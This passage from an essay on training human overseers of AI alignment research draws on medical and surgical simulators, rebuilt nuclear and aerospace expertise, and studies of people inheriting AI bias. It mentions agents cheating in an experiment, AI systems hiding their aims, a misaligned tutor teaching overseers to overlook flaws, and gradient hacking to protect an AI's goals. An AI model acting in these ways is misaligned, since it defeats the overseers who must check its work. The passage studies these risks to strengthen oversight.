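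Most of those studies show only that practice beats no practice. In the same year, William McGaghie and colleagues set a harder test by comparing simulator practice with ordinary clinical training. They included only simulator training with clear goals, repeated practice and feedback, and found 14 studies. The correlation between the type of training and how well people did was 0.71, equivalent to about 2 standard deviations if the groups are the same size. This matches the effect Bloom reported for tutoring and calls for similar caution, because the studies were few, several came from McGaghie's own university, and they tested fairly narrow skills.

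One of these skills was inserting a central line, a tube that goes into a large vein and can carry bacteria into the blood. At a Chicago hospital, Jeffrey Barsuk and colleagues used mastery training, in which junior doctors practiced on a simulator for as long as each needed to pass the same checklist test. After the trained doctors began work in one intensive care unit, its infection rate fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of central line use. In another unit of the same hospital, the rate was about 5 over the study period.

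Barsuk and colleagues did not assign the units at random, but such a large fall in infections is hard to dismiss. An alignment course would struggle to match this result, because doctors already knew which steps prevent infection, the simulator let trainees repeat those steps, and the hospital could count the infections. The checklist also assumed that somebody had already decided the patient needed a central line, which in some cases is the hardest judgment.

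Much less is known about whether simulation improves such decisions. Cook and colleagues' 2011 analysis covered tools that trainees physically handle and excluded patient cases on a computer. An earlier review by Cook and others covered computer cases, which are closer to an overseer's work. Trainees who used them improved their clinical reasoning by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with trainees who had no instruction, but had practically no advantage over trainees who learned in other ways, such as from lectures or paper cases.

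This result counts against the expectation that simulated cases speed up the learning of judgment. Writers of medical cases generally know the right diagnosis, because later tests or the course of the disease have established it. Medical students therefore already have cases with known answers, which alignment lacks, yet they apparently still learn to reason from them at about the ordinary rate. Current AI systems could make the cases more realistic and the feedback better, which might change the result.

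Diagnostic skill also transfers poorly from one case to another. In the 1970s Arthur Elstein and colleagues studied how physicians diagnosed simulated patients, some played by actors, and found that a physician's success on one case did little to predict success on another. Knowledge of the particular disease mattered more than any general method of reasoning. If judging research is similar, a course for overseers would need many cases of each kind of study.

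Doctors improve with practice, but they often get poor feedback on the job. A misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway or go to another hospital. A simulator can correct this by revealing the answer at once, but only if somebody knows it.

### AI tutors for simulated brain surgery

Researchers at McGill University have used a brain surgery simulator to compare AI tutors with human instructors. The student holds two instruments that push back against her hands and tries to remove a virtual tumor without causing bleeding or damaging healthy tissue. The simulator records every movement, so an AI system can measure how much the student's technique differs from that of surgeons.

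In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (2022), Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues divided 70 medical students into three groups. One group got feedback from an AI tutor after each practice operation, another got it from senior trainee surgeons who watched remotely, and the third got none. After five practice operations, everyone did a longer, more realistic one.

A separate AI system scored the operations from −1 for a novice to 1 for an expert. By the end of practice, the AI tutor's students averaged 0.14, while those with human instructors averaged −0.62, about the same as the −0.56 of those without feedback. Experts who did not know how the students had trained also rated recordings of the realistic operation on a seven-point scale. They gave the AI tutor's students 4.63 on average, the instructors' students 4.40 and the students without feedback 3.86,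 but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The AI tutor taught four measurable features of technique that separate experts from novices, and the AI score came from similar measurements of the same movements, so its students had practiced much of what the score measured. The human instructors did not know what the AI system measured. The AI tutor's students may well have learned something, since on one part of the scale experts rated their overall performance clearly above that of students who received no feedback. But the AI score greatly exaggerated their lead over the instructors' students.

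The same thing could happen if a developer used one AI system to teach overseers and a related one to grade them. The trainees might score well because they had learned what the systems reward. At McGill, independent surgeons could watch the recordings, but a developer short of overseers would also be short of independent graders.

The AI tutor also had side effects. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) revisited the recordings of the 23 students with the AI tutor and the 23 without feedback. It compared many features of technique in their first and last practice operations, using 14 neurosurgeons as a standard. The AI tutor's students changed on 52 measures that nobody had taught them and on which the other students did not change.

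The students did less damage to healthy tissue and matched the surgeons on that measure. But they also moved their dominant hand and removed the tumor more slowly than students who had received no feedback, which took them further from the surgeons' standard. Nobody had intended this slowdown, and the tutor's goals had all involved the other hand, alone or together with the dominant one.

The researchers did not correct for testing so many measures, so a few of the 52 changes are probably due to chance. Slowness is also not necessarily bad in a beginner operating near the brain. Still, the tutor's designers found these changes only because the simulator recorded everything and they could compare the trainees with surgeons. An AI tutor that rewards trainee overseers for listing more possible flaws might make them more thorough, but it might also lead them to reject sound studies or spend hours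 on trivial points. To notice the change, the developer would need records of how skilled overseers work.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Instruction in Comparison to Human Expert Instruction* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues) tested a later AI tutor, which gave advice during the operation, with 98 medical students. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) reports that students learned more with this tutor than with human instructors, but the instructors again could not see the AI system's measurements.

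Giglio and colleagues therefore gave the instructors that information. They assigned 88 students to three groups and analyzed the results of 87. In the first group, the AI tutor spoke to the student whenever it detected an error. In the second, a trainee surgeon saw the AI system's alert and read the tutor's exact words aloud. In the third, a trainee surgeon saw the same alert but could explain the problem in his own way.

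By the fifth operation, students whose instructor could speak freely scored 0.26 points higher than students who had only the AI tutor, and students who heard a person read out the AI tutor's words scored 0.23 points higher. Much of the benefit during practice may therefore have come simply from having a person there. When everyone did the sixth operation without help, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

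Students also did the final, more realistic operation without help. Those whose instructor had spoken freely scored 0.20 points higher than the AI tutor's students, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.34. Oddly, they had a clear lead on this harder task but not on the one they had practiced. They may have learned something that helps most when the task changes, or one of the two results may be partly due to chance. The whole session lasted 90 minutes. A single instructor taught everyone in the third group, so the effect of the teaching method cannot be separated from the effect of the instructor.

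*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies with 268 participants, in which AI tutors either replaced or assisted human instructors. Training with AI raised experts' ratings by 0.20 points on the seven-point scale, too little to matter much. Hanna and colleagues have low confidence even in that figure, because it depends mainly on one study with a high risk of bias. They conclude that the evidence does not support replacing human instructors, and that combining them with AI looks better but needs more testing.

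The combination is also the more plausible model for a developer. It saves less expert time than an AI tutor working alone, but it would let one expert see where a trainee is going wrong without watching everything she does. However, all the McGill studies taught hand skills, and none of the students had to decide whether the patient needed surgery.

### What an alignment simulator would lack

Developers of aviation and medical simulators could draw on records of what had gone wrong, tested models of the aircraft or the body, and experienced instructors.

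Trainers learn from accident investigations which situations to prepare people for. The Flight Safety Foundation describes how two crashes that began with a stall (the Colgan accident and one at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994) led to new training and more use of simulators. Hospitals can also follow patients to see whether trained doctors cause fewer infections.

Alignment has some records of this kind, such as the cheating by the agents in Anthropic's experiment. But the most important exercise would use a safety assessment that persuaded competent people and was wrong about something serious. There are few such cases to study, and developers are trying hard not to create more, so there might be enough of them only after overseers have failed.

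The second requirement is a model that behaves like the real thing. Engineers can fly an aircraft, measure how it responds and adjust the simulator until it matches. Stalls are harder to model because collecting the data is dangerous. The Flight Safety Foundation describes one attempt to model them from wind tunnel tests, calculations and expert opinion. Test pilots and airline pilots compared this model with one based on data from the actual aircraft type. They disagreed about some details, such as how much the aircraft should shake, but agreed that the method seemed workable where flight data was impractical to get.

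An alignment simulator would be unusually realistic in that trainees could use the same tools and run the same experiments as on the job, since overseers work with documents, code and transcripts. Practicing the procedural parts of reviewing might be essentially the same as doing them. Researchers can also deliberately build flaws into AI models for trainees to find.

Nobody knows how closely the planted flaws resemble those that a more capable system would develop in ordinary training. The stall model's designers could check it against data from a real aircraft and against the knowledge of pilots who had flown real aircraft. Nobody has comparable data on a highly capable AI system that is hiding its aims, so a developer would have no way to check even a detailed simulation of one. If the planted flaws left traces that real flaws do not, trainees would learn to look for those traces, and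 they could become more confident without getting any better at the job.

A developer can do more about instructors than about any other requirement. Trainee surgeons taught the students at McGill, and senior surgeons had already established what good technique looks like. In alignment, some people can teach others to recognize known mistakes in research and can record how they do it, but they have never had to judge an AI system much more capable than themselves. Airline instructors may never have experienced a double engine failure either, but they can rely on a simulator that others have checked against a real aircraft.

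## Lost and rebuilt expertise in nuclear weapons and aerospace

A developer that puts off training overseers expects to be able to train experts when it needs them. Governments have done something similar when they let specialist skills lapse and rebuilt them years later. Their experience gives some idea of how long rebuilding takes and how to tell whether it has worked.

### Whether a country could forget how to make nuclear weapons

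In a 1995 paper reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons designers depend on tacit knowledge as well as physics, and that this knowledge decays when nobody practices it. They argued that if about two generations passed without anyone designing or making a weapon, people who wanted one would have to reinvent part of the craft, even with the old documents. They were disputing the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in every university library.

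The physicists of the Second World War did not expect practical skill to matter much. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers among them said that a newcomer who already knew the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. They estimated that the United States had only 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s. One had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but found the subject "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, who reviewed their predictions and their interpretations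 of test results.

Much of the designers' judgment concerned small departures from the plan. For each type of weapon, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 requests a month to judge whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. An overseer who finds a minor flaw in a study similarly has to decide whether it changes the conclusion.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's other evidence comes from countries that built the bomb after the United States. The first American bomb took about three years, from 1942 to 1945. The Soviet Union took four, although a spy had given its scientists a detailed description of the American weapon. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, later said that the description had not much reduced the number of experiments they had to do. Britain took five years, although more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote down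 what they remembered. In 1944 British planners had expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the program employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

These times are a poor measure of how hard it was to recover the design skills, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, and some had less money or urgency than the United States. The designers who stressed the importance of their own judgment had a motive to do so, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, but colleagues who favored the ban agreed that this judgment was important. Every country's first test also seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skills were so hard to recreate.

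Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one factor that could make disarmament harder to reverse.

### Three physicists and the open literature

The Nth Country Experiment is the best evidence on the other side. In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon without any secret information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the team finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Dobson later recalled hearing that the weapon would have produced an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

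The laboratory tried hard to keep its own expertise out of the experiment. The committee supervising the physicists communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression. This makes the result unusually good evidence that talented newcomers can make substantial progress without an expert working alongside them.

The physicists were very talented, however. James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the project's report, placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They had computer support and two decades of published research that the wartime scientists had lacked, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The project still took almost three years instead of the planned one. Nobody built the weapon, so they never faced most of the practical problems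 that had delayed the Soviet and British programs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that simple designs tolerate mistakes and that judgment matters most for advanced weapons with little margin for error. This is consistent with the experiment's result, since the physicists produced one basic design on paper. A developer could take some encouragement from this, because if overseeing alignment research tolerates mistakes in the same way, a few very able people might learn it from the literature in a couple of years.

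But the physicists did not know whether their design would work until Frank told them after their final briefing at Livermore. The newcomers had produced the design, but they needed an experienced designer to say whether it was sound. An overseer's job would be closer to judging a design, as Frank did, than to producing one.

### Fogbank and an impurity nobody had noticed

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The United States stopped making it around the end of the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American warheads, decided to make it again for a refurbished version of the W76.

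By then, the agency had lost almost everything it knew about the process, according to a 2009 Los Alamos journal article described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records in the 1980s and that nearly everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. Fox News reported that the refurbishment had to wait while experts searched the old records.

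NNSA built a new plant, tried to make small amounts of Fogbank elsewhere in the meantime, and looked for a safer substitute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* puts the plant's cost at $50 million.

The new plant's staff reconstructed the old process as closely as they could, but the product was not good enough. The Los Alamos article explains that one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original makers had set a maximum for the impurity but no minimum, because they did not know it was useful. Once the new staff understood the impurity's role, they could control it deliberately.

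The NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in 2008, eight years after the decision to restart production. The GAO blamed the problems with Fogbank for $69 million in extra costs and a delay of at least a year.

*Curating the Stockpile*, by the antinuclear group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, draws a different lesson from the loss of Fogbank. It argues that people had cited the loss as a reason to design new warheads, but NNSA recovered the material once it made doing so a priority. That is a fair point, and it applies to alignment too, since researchers who say that nobody could replace them quickly have an interest in being believed. But the recovery still took years, even though the plant was copying a material that had worked before.

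The original makers were unaware of the impurity's role, so it was not even tacit knowledge. Interviewing every retired worker would not have revealed it, and an AI tutor that had learned the process from complete records might well have taught people to remove the impurity. The new staff discovered the problem because they knew what good Fogbank was like and could tell that theirs was worse.

Good alignment researchers may also have habits that matter more than they realize, such as reading raw transcripts before looking at the averages. A course built from interviews could easily leave these out. To notice the gap, a developer would have to compare graduates of the quick course with people trained in the ordinary way, so it would need to have already trained some people that way.

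### Making plutonium pits again

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver could make more than a thousand pits a year until 1989, when production stopped after federal agents raided the plant over environmental violations. Production never resumed, and contractors later demolished the buildings.

Los Alamos kept part of the expertise. It had made the first pits in 1945 and continued to research plutonium. It made about 30 pits for one type of warhead between 2007 and the early 2010s, then stopped again.

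NNSA has planned since 2018 to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 a year at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. In January 2023, the GAO said this was probably the agency's largest investment in weapons production infrastructure so far.

The target dates have moved repeatedly. Los Alamos Study Group's *DOE/NNSA War Reserve (WR) pit production commitments and results at LANL* (2025), a watchdog organization's table, shows that in March 2022 NNSA expected to make 30 pits in 2026. A year later, it estimated a 50 percent chance of reaching 30 a year by late 2030. The agency approved the first new pit for the stockpile in October 2024.

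Officials have since become more optimistic. In January 2026, the deputy director for weapons said the laboratory was ahead of schedule to make 30 pits a year by 2028, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 4*. In August, the head of NNSA said work was moving faster than people had thought possible, with the aim of making 100 pits by December 2028, according to a report reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group.

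Outsiders cannot easily check this. The law required at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024 and 20 in fiscal 2025. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether Los Alamos had met the requirement, NNSA said the answer was classified. Arms Control Today's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* reports that the GAO found delays in installing equipment there. The GAO also expected the Savannah River plant to cost more than $22 billion and to be finished in September 2035, 46 years after production stopped at Rocky Flats.

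Most of that money will pay for buildings and equipment that can handle plutonium safely, so the total overstates the cost of rebuilding expertise. Overseers of alignment research need no comparable facilities. Los Alamos kept some experienced people, but it also had a working plutonium facility, so keeping those people may not be why it is ahead.

NNSA may also have had more time than it thought. A short scientific review in 2019 urged the agency to restore pit production quickly. According to Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026), newer research suggests that existing pits are deteriorating slowly, so the country can probably wait longer for replacements. A developer whose next AI system arrives before its overseers are ready has no such extra time unless it is willing to delay the system.

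### Restarting part of a Moon rocket

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. *Blast from the Past* (2013) reports that 65 of them flew between 1967 and 1973. The plans survive, though people sometimes claim that NASA lost them, and so do several engines. But much of the builders' undocumented knowledge was lost. Workers had assembled the engines by hand, under great time pressure, and each engine had quirks that did not appear in the drawings.

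Around 2013, a group of young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center set out to learn how the F-1 rocket engine worked. They took one apart and refurbished it (SpaceRef, *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator*, 2013). They also collected parts from museums, including the Smithsonian, and scanned them to make computer models (Physics Today, *NASA tests Saturn V engine parts*, 2013).

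On January 10, 2013, the young engineers ran the gas generator, which drives the F-1 engine's pumps, for 20 seconds. NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* reports that modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s. The engineers therefore knew some things about the part that its designers had not known.

This was a quick and fairly small project, but the engineers had refurbished one part of an existing engine, which is much easier than building a new engine and trusting it to carry a crew. A company later proposed a modernized F-1 for NASA's next large rocket, but NASA did not adopt it.

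The engineers could learn so much because somebody had kept the engines. Alignment researchers could help newcomers in the same way by preserving whole projects, including failed runs, abandoned ideas and arguments about what the results meant. A trainee could then examine an old study in detail and rerun it. That would help her understand how good research works, though she would still have to learn to judge a study whose outcome nobody knows.

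### British submarines after a gap in orders

Britain's Astute submarines followed the Vanguard class after a long gap in design and construction. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study by the American research institute RAND for the Ministry of Defence, found that design and building skills had decayed during the gap, and that the ministry had neither expected this nor included the cost of rebuilding them in its estimates. After the Cold War, the government had also cut its own professional staff and given private companies responsibilities they were not ready for.

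The ministry expected new 3D design software to reduce the labor needed, but it did not. The program eventually got help from Electric Boat, an American shipyard that had continued to design and build nuclear submarines. In 2009 the House of Commons Defence Committee reported that the program was 57 months late and 53 percent, or £1.35 billion, over budget. The first submarine entered service in 2010.

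The gap was only one of several causes of the overrun. If lost skills accounted for a third of it, or £450 million, that money would have paid 1,000 people £50,000 a year for nine years. Keeping them would have made sense only if they had useful work, because people also lose skills when idle. RAND concludes that the government should have understood what the gap would cost, not that it should necessarily have avoided the gap.

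An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (2012) similarly warns that American skills in submarine design, construction and management decay unless organizations deliberately preserve them, including by recording failures as well as successes.

The ministry's own loss of expertise is especially relevant to overseers. It had reduced its ability to check the work while handing more of it to someone else, which left it closer to the position of the client in Wentworth's sketch. RAND recommends that the ministry be an "intelligent customer" and start preparing future managers and technical staff long before any particular program begins. A developer would repeat the ministry's mistake if it handed alignment research to AI systems before training people to judge the results.

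### Designers who have never seen a nuclear test

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Los Alamos has since had to train weapons designers who know nuclear tests only from records and simulations. Unlike Rocky Flats, the laboratory never closed, so the newcomers could learn from people who had designed and tested weapons.

Los Alamos used veteran weapons designers as teachers and reviewers. It also set up a classified institute, called TITANS, where newer staff attended lectures and did a research project under experienced designers. In Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist describes veterans trying to teach a new generation through simulated tests. They also had to work out how to use modern physics to interpret data from the 1950s and 1960s left in filing cabinets.

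The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, so a trainee can predict the result of an old test and then compare her prediction with what happened. Overseers mostly lack this kind of check. Weapons designers had long checked their computer programs in the same way. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said that nobody used a new program until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests.

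However, the old tests cannot settle every question that the new designers face. A trainee who correctly predicts a 1965 test could still misjudge the weapons designers must assess now, which are older than anyone expected and have some replaced parts.

In an earlier pause, the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years starting in 1958, and some senior staff left. Those who remained relied more on their computer programs and trusted them more, without any new evidence that the programs were right. One interviewee said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left." After testing resumed, one test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how much aging affected their weapons.

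Senior figures at Los Alamos worried in 1993 that this would happen again. One predicted that plenty of people would be willing to approve weapons they had not tested, especially weapons they had designed themselves. Computer models have improved greatly since then, and the laboratories run many experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The laboratories' directors report every year on whether the country needs to resume testing, and so far they have not said that it does. But the evidence behind their reports comes increasingly from people who learned their trade without tests, so the reports cannot by themselves show how well that training worked.

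Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to knowledge, including mentoring and the deliberate transfer of skills that manuals and databases do not contain. More than 30 years after the last U.S. nuclear test, the laboratory still depends on people teaching one another, even though it has some of the world's most powerful computers.

### How the efforts compare

| Effort | What lapsed | What survived | Time | Money | How people judged success |
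|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Production, from about 1989 | Incomplete records and very few experienced staff | 8 years, from 2000 to 2008 | $50 million for a plant and $69 million in extra costs | They compared the new material with the old standard |
| Plutonium pits | Large-scale production, from 1989 | A research facility and some experienced staff at Los Alamos | Still unfinished in 2026 | More than $22 billion for the Savannah River plant alone | NNSA inspects and certifies them without a nuclear test |
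| F-1 engine | Production, and flights after 1973 | Documents and complete engines | A short project | Small, since it reused old parts | They fired one refurbished part |
| Astute submarines | Design and building skills, after the Vanguard class | A shipyard, some of its workforce, and an active American yard | 57 months longer than planned | £1.35 billion over budget | Sea trials |
| Weapons designers | Nuclear tests, from 1992 | Veterans, computer programs and records of more than 1,000 tests | Continuous since 1992 | Part of a large annual budget | They reproduce old results and review one another's work |

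The costs vary too much for an average to be meaningful. The F-1 engineers had the easiest task because they had the engine itself and could find out in 20 seconds whether it worked. The Fogbank staff also had a standard to meet, but they lacked a reliable recipe. The people training weapons designers have had plenty of time and money but have no final test that could show they were wrong.

These cases probably make rebuilding look harder than it usually is. Auditors and historians write about programs that run late, and few people study the many skills that organizations recover without much trouble. Still, Fogbank and Astute are a reasonable warning about planning, because in both cases the people in charge set a schedule before they recognized how much expertise they had lost.

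### Whether alignment has as much to lose

People who rebuilt these skills were trying to recover something that had worked, such as the Saturn V. Alignment has no comparable success to reconstruct, because nobody has yet aligned an AI system much more capable than people.

This helps the case for waiting in one respect, because a newcomer to a young field has less to catch up on. If today's experts know only a little more than a bright graduate student about judging AI-produced research, little is lost by letting their number stay small. The first American bomb is also an example of people becoming experts under pressure. The people who built it had never designed a nuclear weapon, and they did it in about three years, less time than any later country took.

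But those people included some of the best physicists in the world, and they had almost unlimited government money and a decisive test at the end. The Soviet and British teams that followed also knew that the task was possible, which the Americans had not known when they began. An overseer in training could not rely on a decisive test, and she would not know whether the problem she was working on had a solution.

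When expertise in a field is less settled, a developer loses less by letting the field shrink, but it also has more trouble telling whether a crash program has rebuilt it. Fogbank's new makers could compare their product with the old material, but a developer can compare new overseers only with existing ones, who disagree about which research is good.

However, the developer would probably have a few experienced alignment researchers and want many more. Its situation would be closer to that of Los Alamos after 1992 than to that of the Fogbank plant in 2000. The comparison to Los Alamos holds only if the developer keeps those researchers active in the meantime.

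### What an AI tutor would have changed

None of these programs had an AI system that could teach, so the closest comparison is with efforts to buy tools in place of experience. Iraq tried to develop nuclear weapons from the mid-1970s and had not succeeded when the Gulf War ended its program in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how it bought computers, specialized equipment and relevant software, and thoroughly searched the published literature. A 1981 Israeli air raid had set the program back, and inspectors disagreed about how close it was to a weapon, but a shortage of skilled people was one of its main weaknesses. The British ministry made a milder version of the same mistake when it hoped its design software could make up for lost experience.

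A capable AI tutor would be far more useful than any of those tools, because it can answer questions, find gaps in someone's understanding and explain old documents to newcomers. It could probably have shortened several of the rebuilding efforts. At the Fogbank plant, it could have compared the old and new processes step by step and suggested early on that the missing impurity might matter. At Marshall, it could have helped the engineers read thousands of old drawings. In Barrow, where Britain builds its submarines, it might have taught inexperienced designers and done some of their routine work.

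AI assistance would have helped less where people had to wait for physical work. The Fogbank staff had to make batches of the material and see how they turned out, and Los Alamos has to install equipment in a working plutonium facility. Alignment research involves less of this waiting, because most of its experiments run on computers and AI systems can carry out many of them at once. The eight years Fogbank took and the five Britain took to build its bomb are therefore probably poor estimates of how long training overseers would take.

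Even with faster teaching, the Fogbank staff would have needed a standard for the finished material, and Dobson and Selden would have needed someone who could tell them whether their design would work. The 1958 pause in testing is the most worrying precedent for a developer with good AI tutors, because weapons designers during the pause also had tools that were improving quickly. They trusted those tools more as experienced people left, and they found out how wrong they had been about how weapons age only because the United States started testing again.

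## The circularity of AI systems training the people who oversee AI

The weapons designers who came to trust their computer programs during the 1958 pause had at least learned their trade from other people. Overseers trained by AI tutors would have learned from AI how to judge AI. One can argue that this defeats much of the purpose of having them:

1. Developers need human overseers because they cannot yet trust AI systems to judge whether AI-produced alignment research is sound.
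2. If training starts late, overseers will get most of their judgment from AI tutors.
3. The tutors are likely to share errors with the AI systems that produce the research.
4. People tend to pick up their teachers' errors.
5. An overseer's approval adds assurance only to the extent that she would have caught flaws the AI systems missed.
6. So the approval of an overseer trained by AI adds less assurance than it seems to.

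The conclusion leaves open how much less. If the loss is small, a developer could accept it in exchange for faster training.

### Sources that vouch for themselves

Philosophers have long asked whether a source of belief can be used to show that it is itself reliable. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston considered how anyone could show that the senses are reliable. A person can check what she sees by touching it, but then she is relying on her senses again. Alston thought such an argument could still justify her belief that her senses are reliable, provided they really were. This is little help to a developer that still has to find out whether its AI systems are reliable.

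Jonathan Vogel gives a simpler case in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver named Roxanne believes her fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the reading is correct. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable. She has never checked the tank, and she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge.

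Stewart Cohen's *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) describes a father and son shopping for a red table. The son worries that the table might be white with red lights shining on it. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it can't be white under red lights. This answer should not satisfy the son.

An overseer could make a similar mistake. If an AI tutor taught her what a sound study looks like, her approval of a related system's studies is weaker evidence of their quality than she might think. But unlike Roxanne, she can also rerun the code, talk to colleagues and notice when an explanation makes no sense, so her judgment is partly independent of the tutor.

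Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) is about how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. She can consider their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified assessors say about them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. A novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens, but alignment offers few such tests.

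Goldman also explained why agreement can mislead. If a guru's followers believe everything he says, the agreement of a thousand followers is no better evidence than the guru's word alone. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if she would be less likely to agree when he is wrong.

### What a second approval is worth

The same reasoning gives a measure of what an overseer adds after an AI reviewer has approved a study:

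value of her approval = chance that she approves a sound study ÷ chance that she approves a flawed study the AI reviewer missed

Suppose an AI reviewer checks a set of studies that includes 100 flawed ones, and it misses 20 of those. A human overseer checking the same set would also miss 20 of the flawed studies. If her misses are unrelated to the AI's, she misses a fifth of the AI's 20, so both miss only four. If she learned from that AI and misses 80 percent of what it misses, both miss 16.

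| Who reviews after the AI | Flawed studies she would miss on her own (of 100) | Flawed studies that escape both | Value of her approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overseer with independent misses | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| An overseer trained by the AI | 20 | 16 | 1.25 |
| A weaker overseer with independent misses | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| A follower who misses exactly what the AI misses | 20 | 20 | 1 |

Working alone, the overseer trained by the AI and the independent overseer each find 80 of the 100 flaws, so an ordinary test taken without AI would give them the same score. The weaker overseer would score much lower, even though she is more useful as a second reviewer than the one trained by the AI, so a developer that hired on test scores alone would choose the wrong person.

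Better training would not necessarily fix this. The overseer trained by the AI misses only four of the 80 flaws that the AI catches. If she learned to find those four, her score would rise to 84, but she would still miss 16 flawed studies.

The figure of 80 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the overlap for people reviewing alignment research. It could arise in four ways:

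- The tutor makes the same mistakes as the AI researcher, so it cannot warn trainees about them.
- Trainees absorb the tutor's standards, including the mistaken ones.
- The tutor persuades trainees of particular conclusions that are wrong.
- A misaligned tutor deliberately teaches trainees to overlook something.

An AI system can persuade people of something false without bad intent, either because it is mistaken or because its training rewarded answers that people liked.

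### Errors the tutor shares with the researcher

Bowkis and colleagues list several reasons why AI systems' errors may be correlated. Besides sharing weights and data, systems may have picked up the same biases from a shared reward model, which scores answers during training. The people who review their work may also share biases, and the studies may all rely on the same methods.

Some of these connections are hard to see because a group of studies can be dependent even when every pair is independent. With two fair coin tosses and a bet on whether they match, for example, any two of the three results are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. An overseer who compared such studies only in pairs would miss the dependence.

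The connections can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new AI system that learns gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own training to protect its aims. Every study that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. A course built on those studies would also become unreliable, and every overseer who had taken it might make the same mistake.

### Standards people absorb from an AI system

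In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI system's errors after its recommendations stop. Participants sorted images of tissue samples for an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. Some participants also saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system. The recommendation was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had 40 percent dark cells.

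In one experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misclassified 35 percent of these samples, compared with 6 percent for those without it. After the AI was switched off, the people who had used it still misclassified 18 percent, compared with 5 percent for the others. In another experiment, people misclassified 37 percent of these samples with the AI and 33 percent after it was removed, while people who had not yet used it misclassified 7 percent.

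The bias also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never judged. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI sorted an average of 3.72 of these five samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 for people who had not used it yet. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again, rather than having learned the bias.

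Participants who first practiced without AI still did worse once it was turned on, with their error rate rising from 7 percent to 37 percent. About 81 percent of all participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, so knowing that a tutor is sometimes wrong is evidently not enough to avoid its errors.

The same researchers replicated the result in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Some of the 243 participants in their third experiment read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. When everyone later worked without AI, the error rate on the affected samples was 24 percent for people who had used AI without a warning, 15 percent for people who had used it after a warning, and 6 percent for people who had never used it. The warned group's error rate was not clearly different from either of the others. The warning also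 made little difference while participants were using the AI, and there was no evidence that it stopped the bias from spreading to the ambiguous samples.

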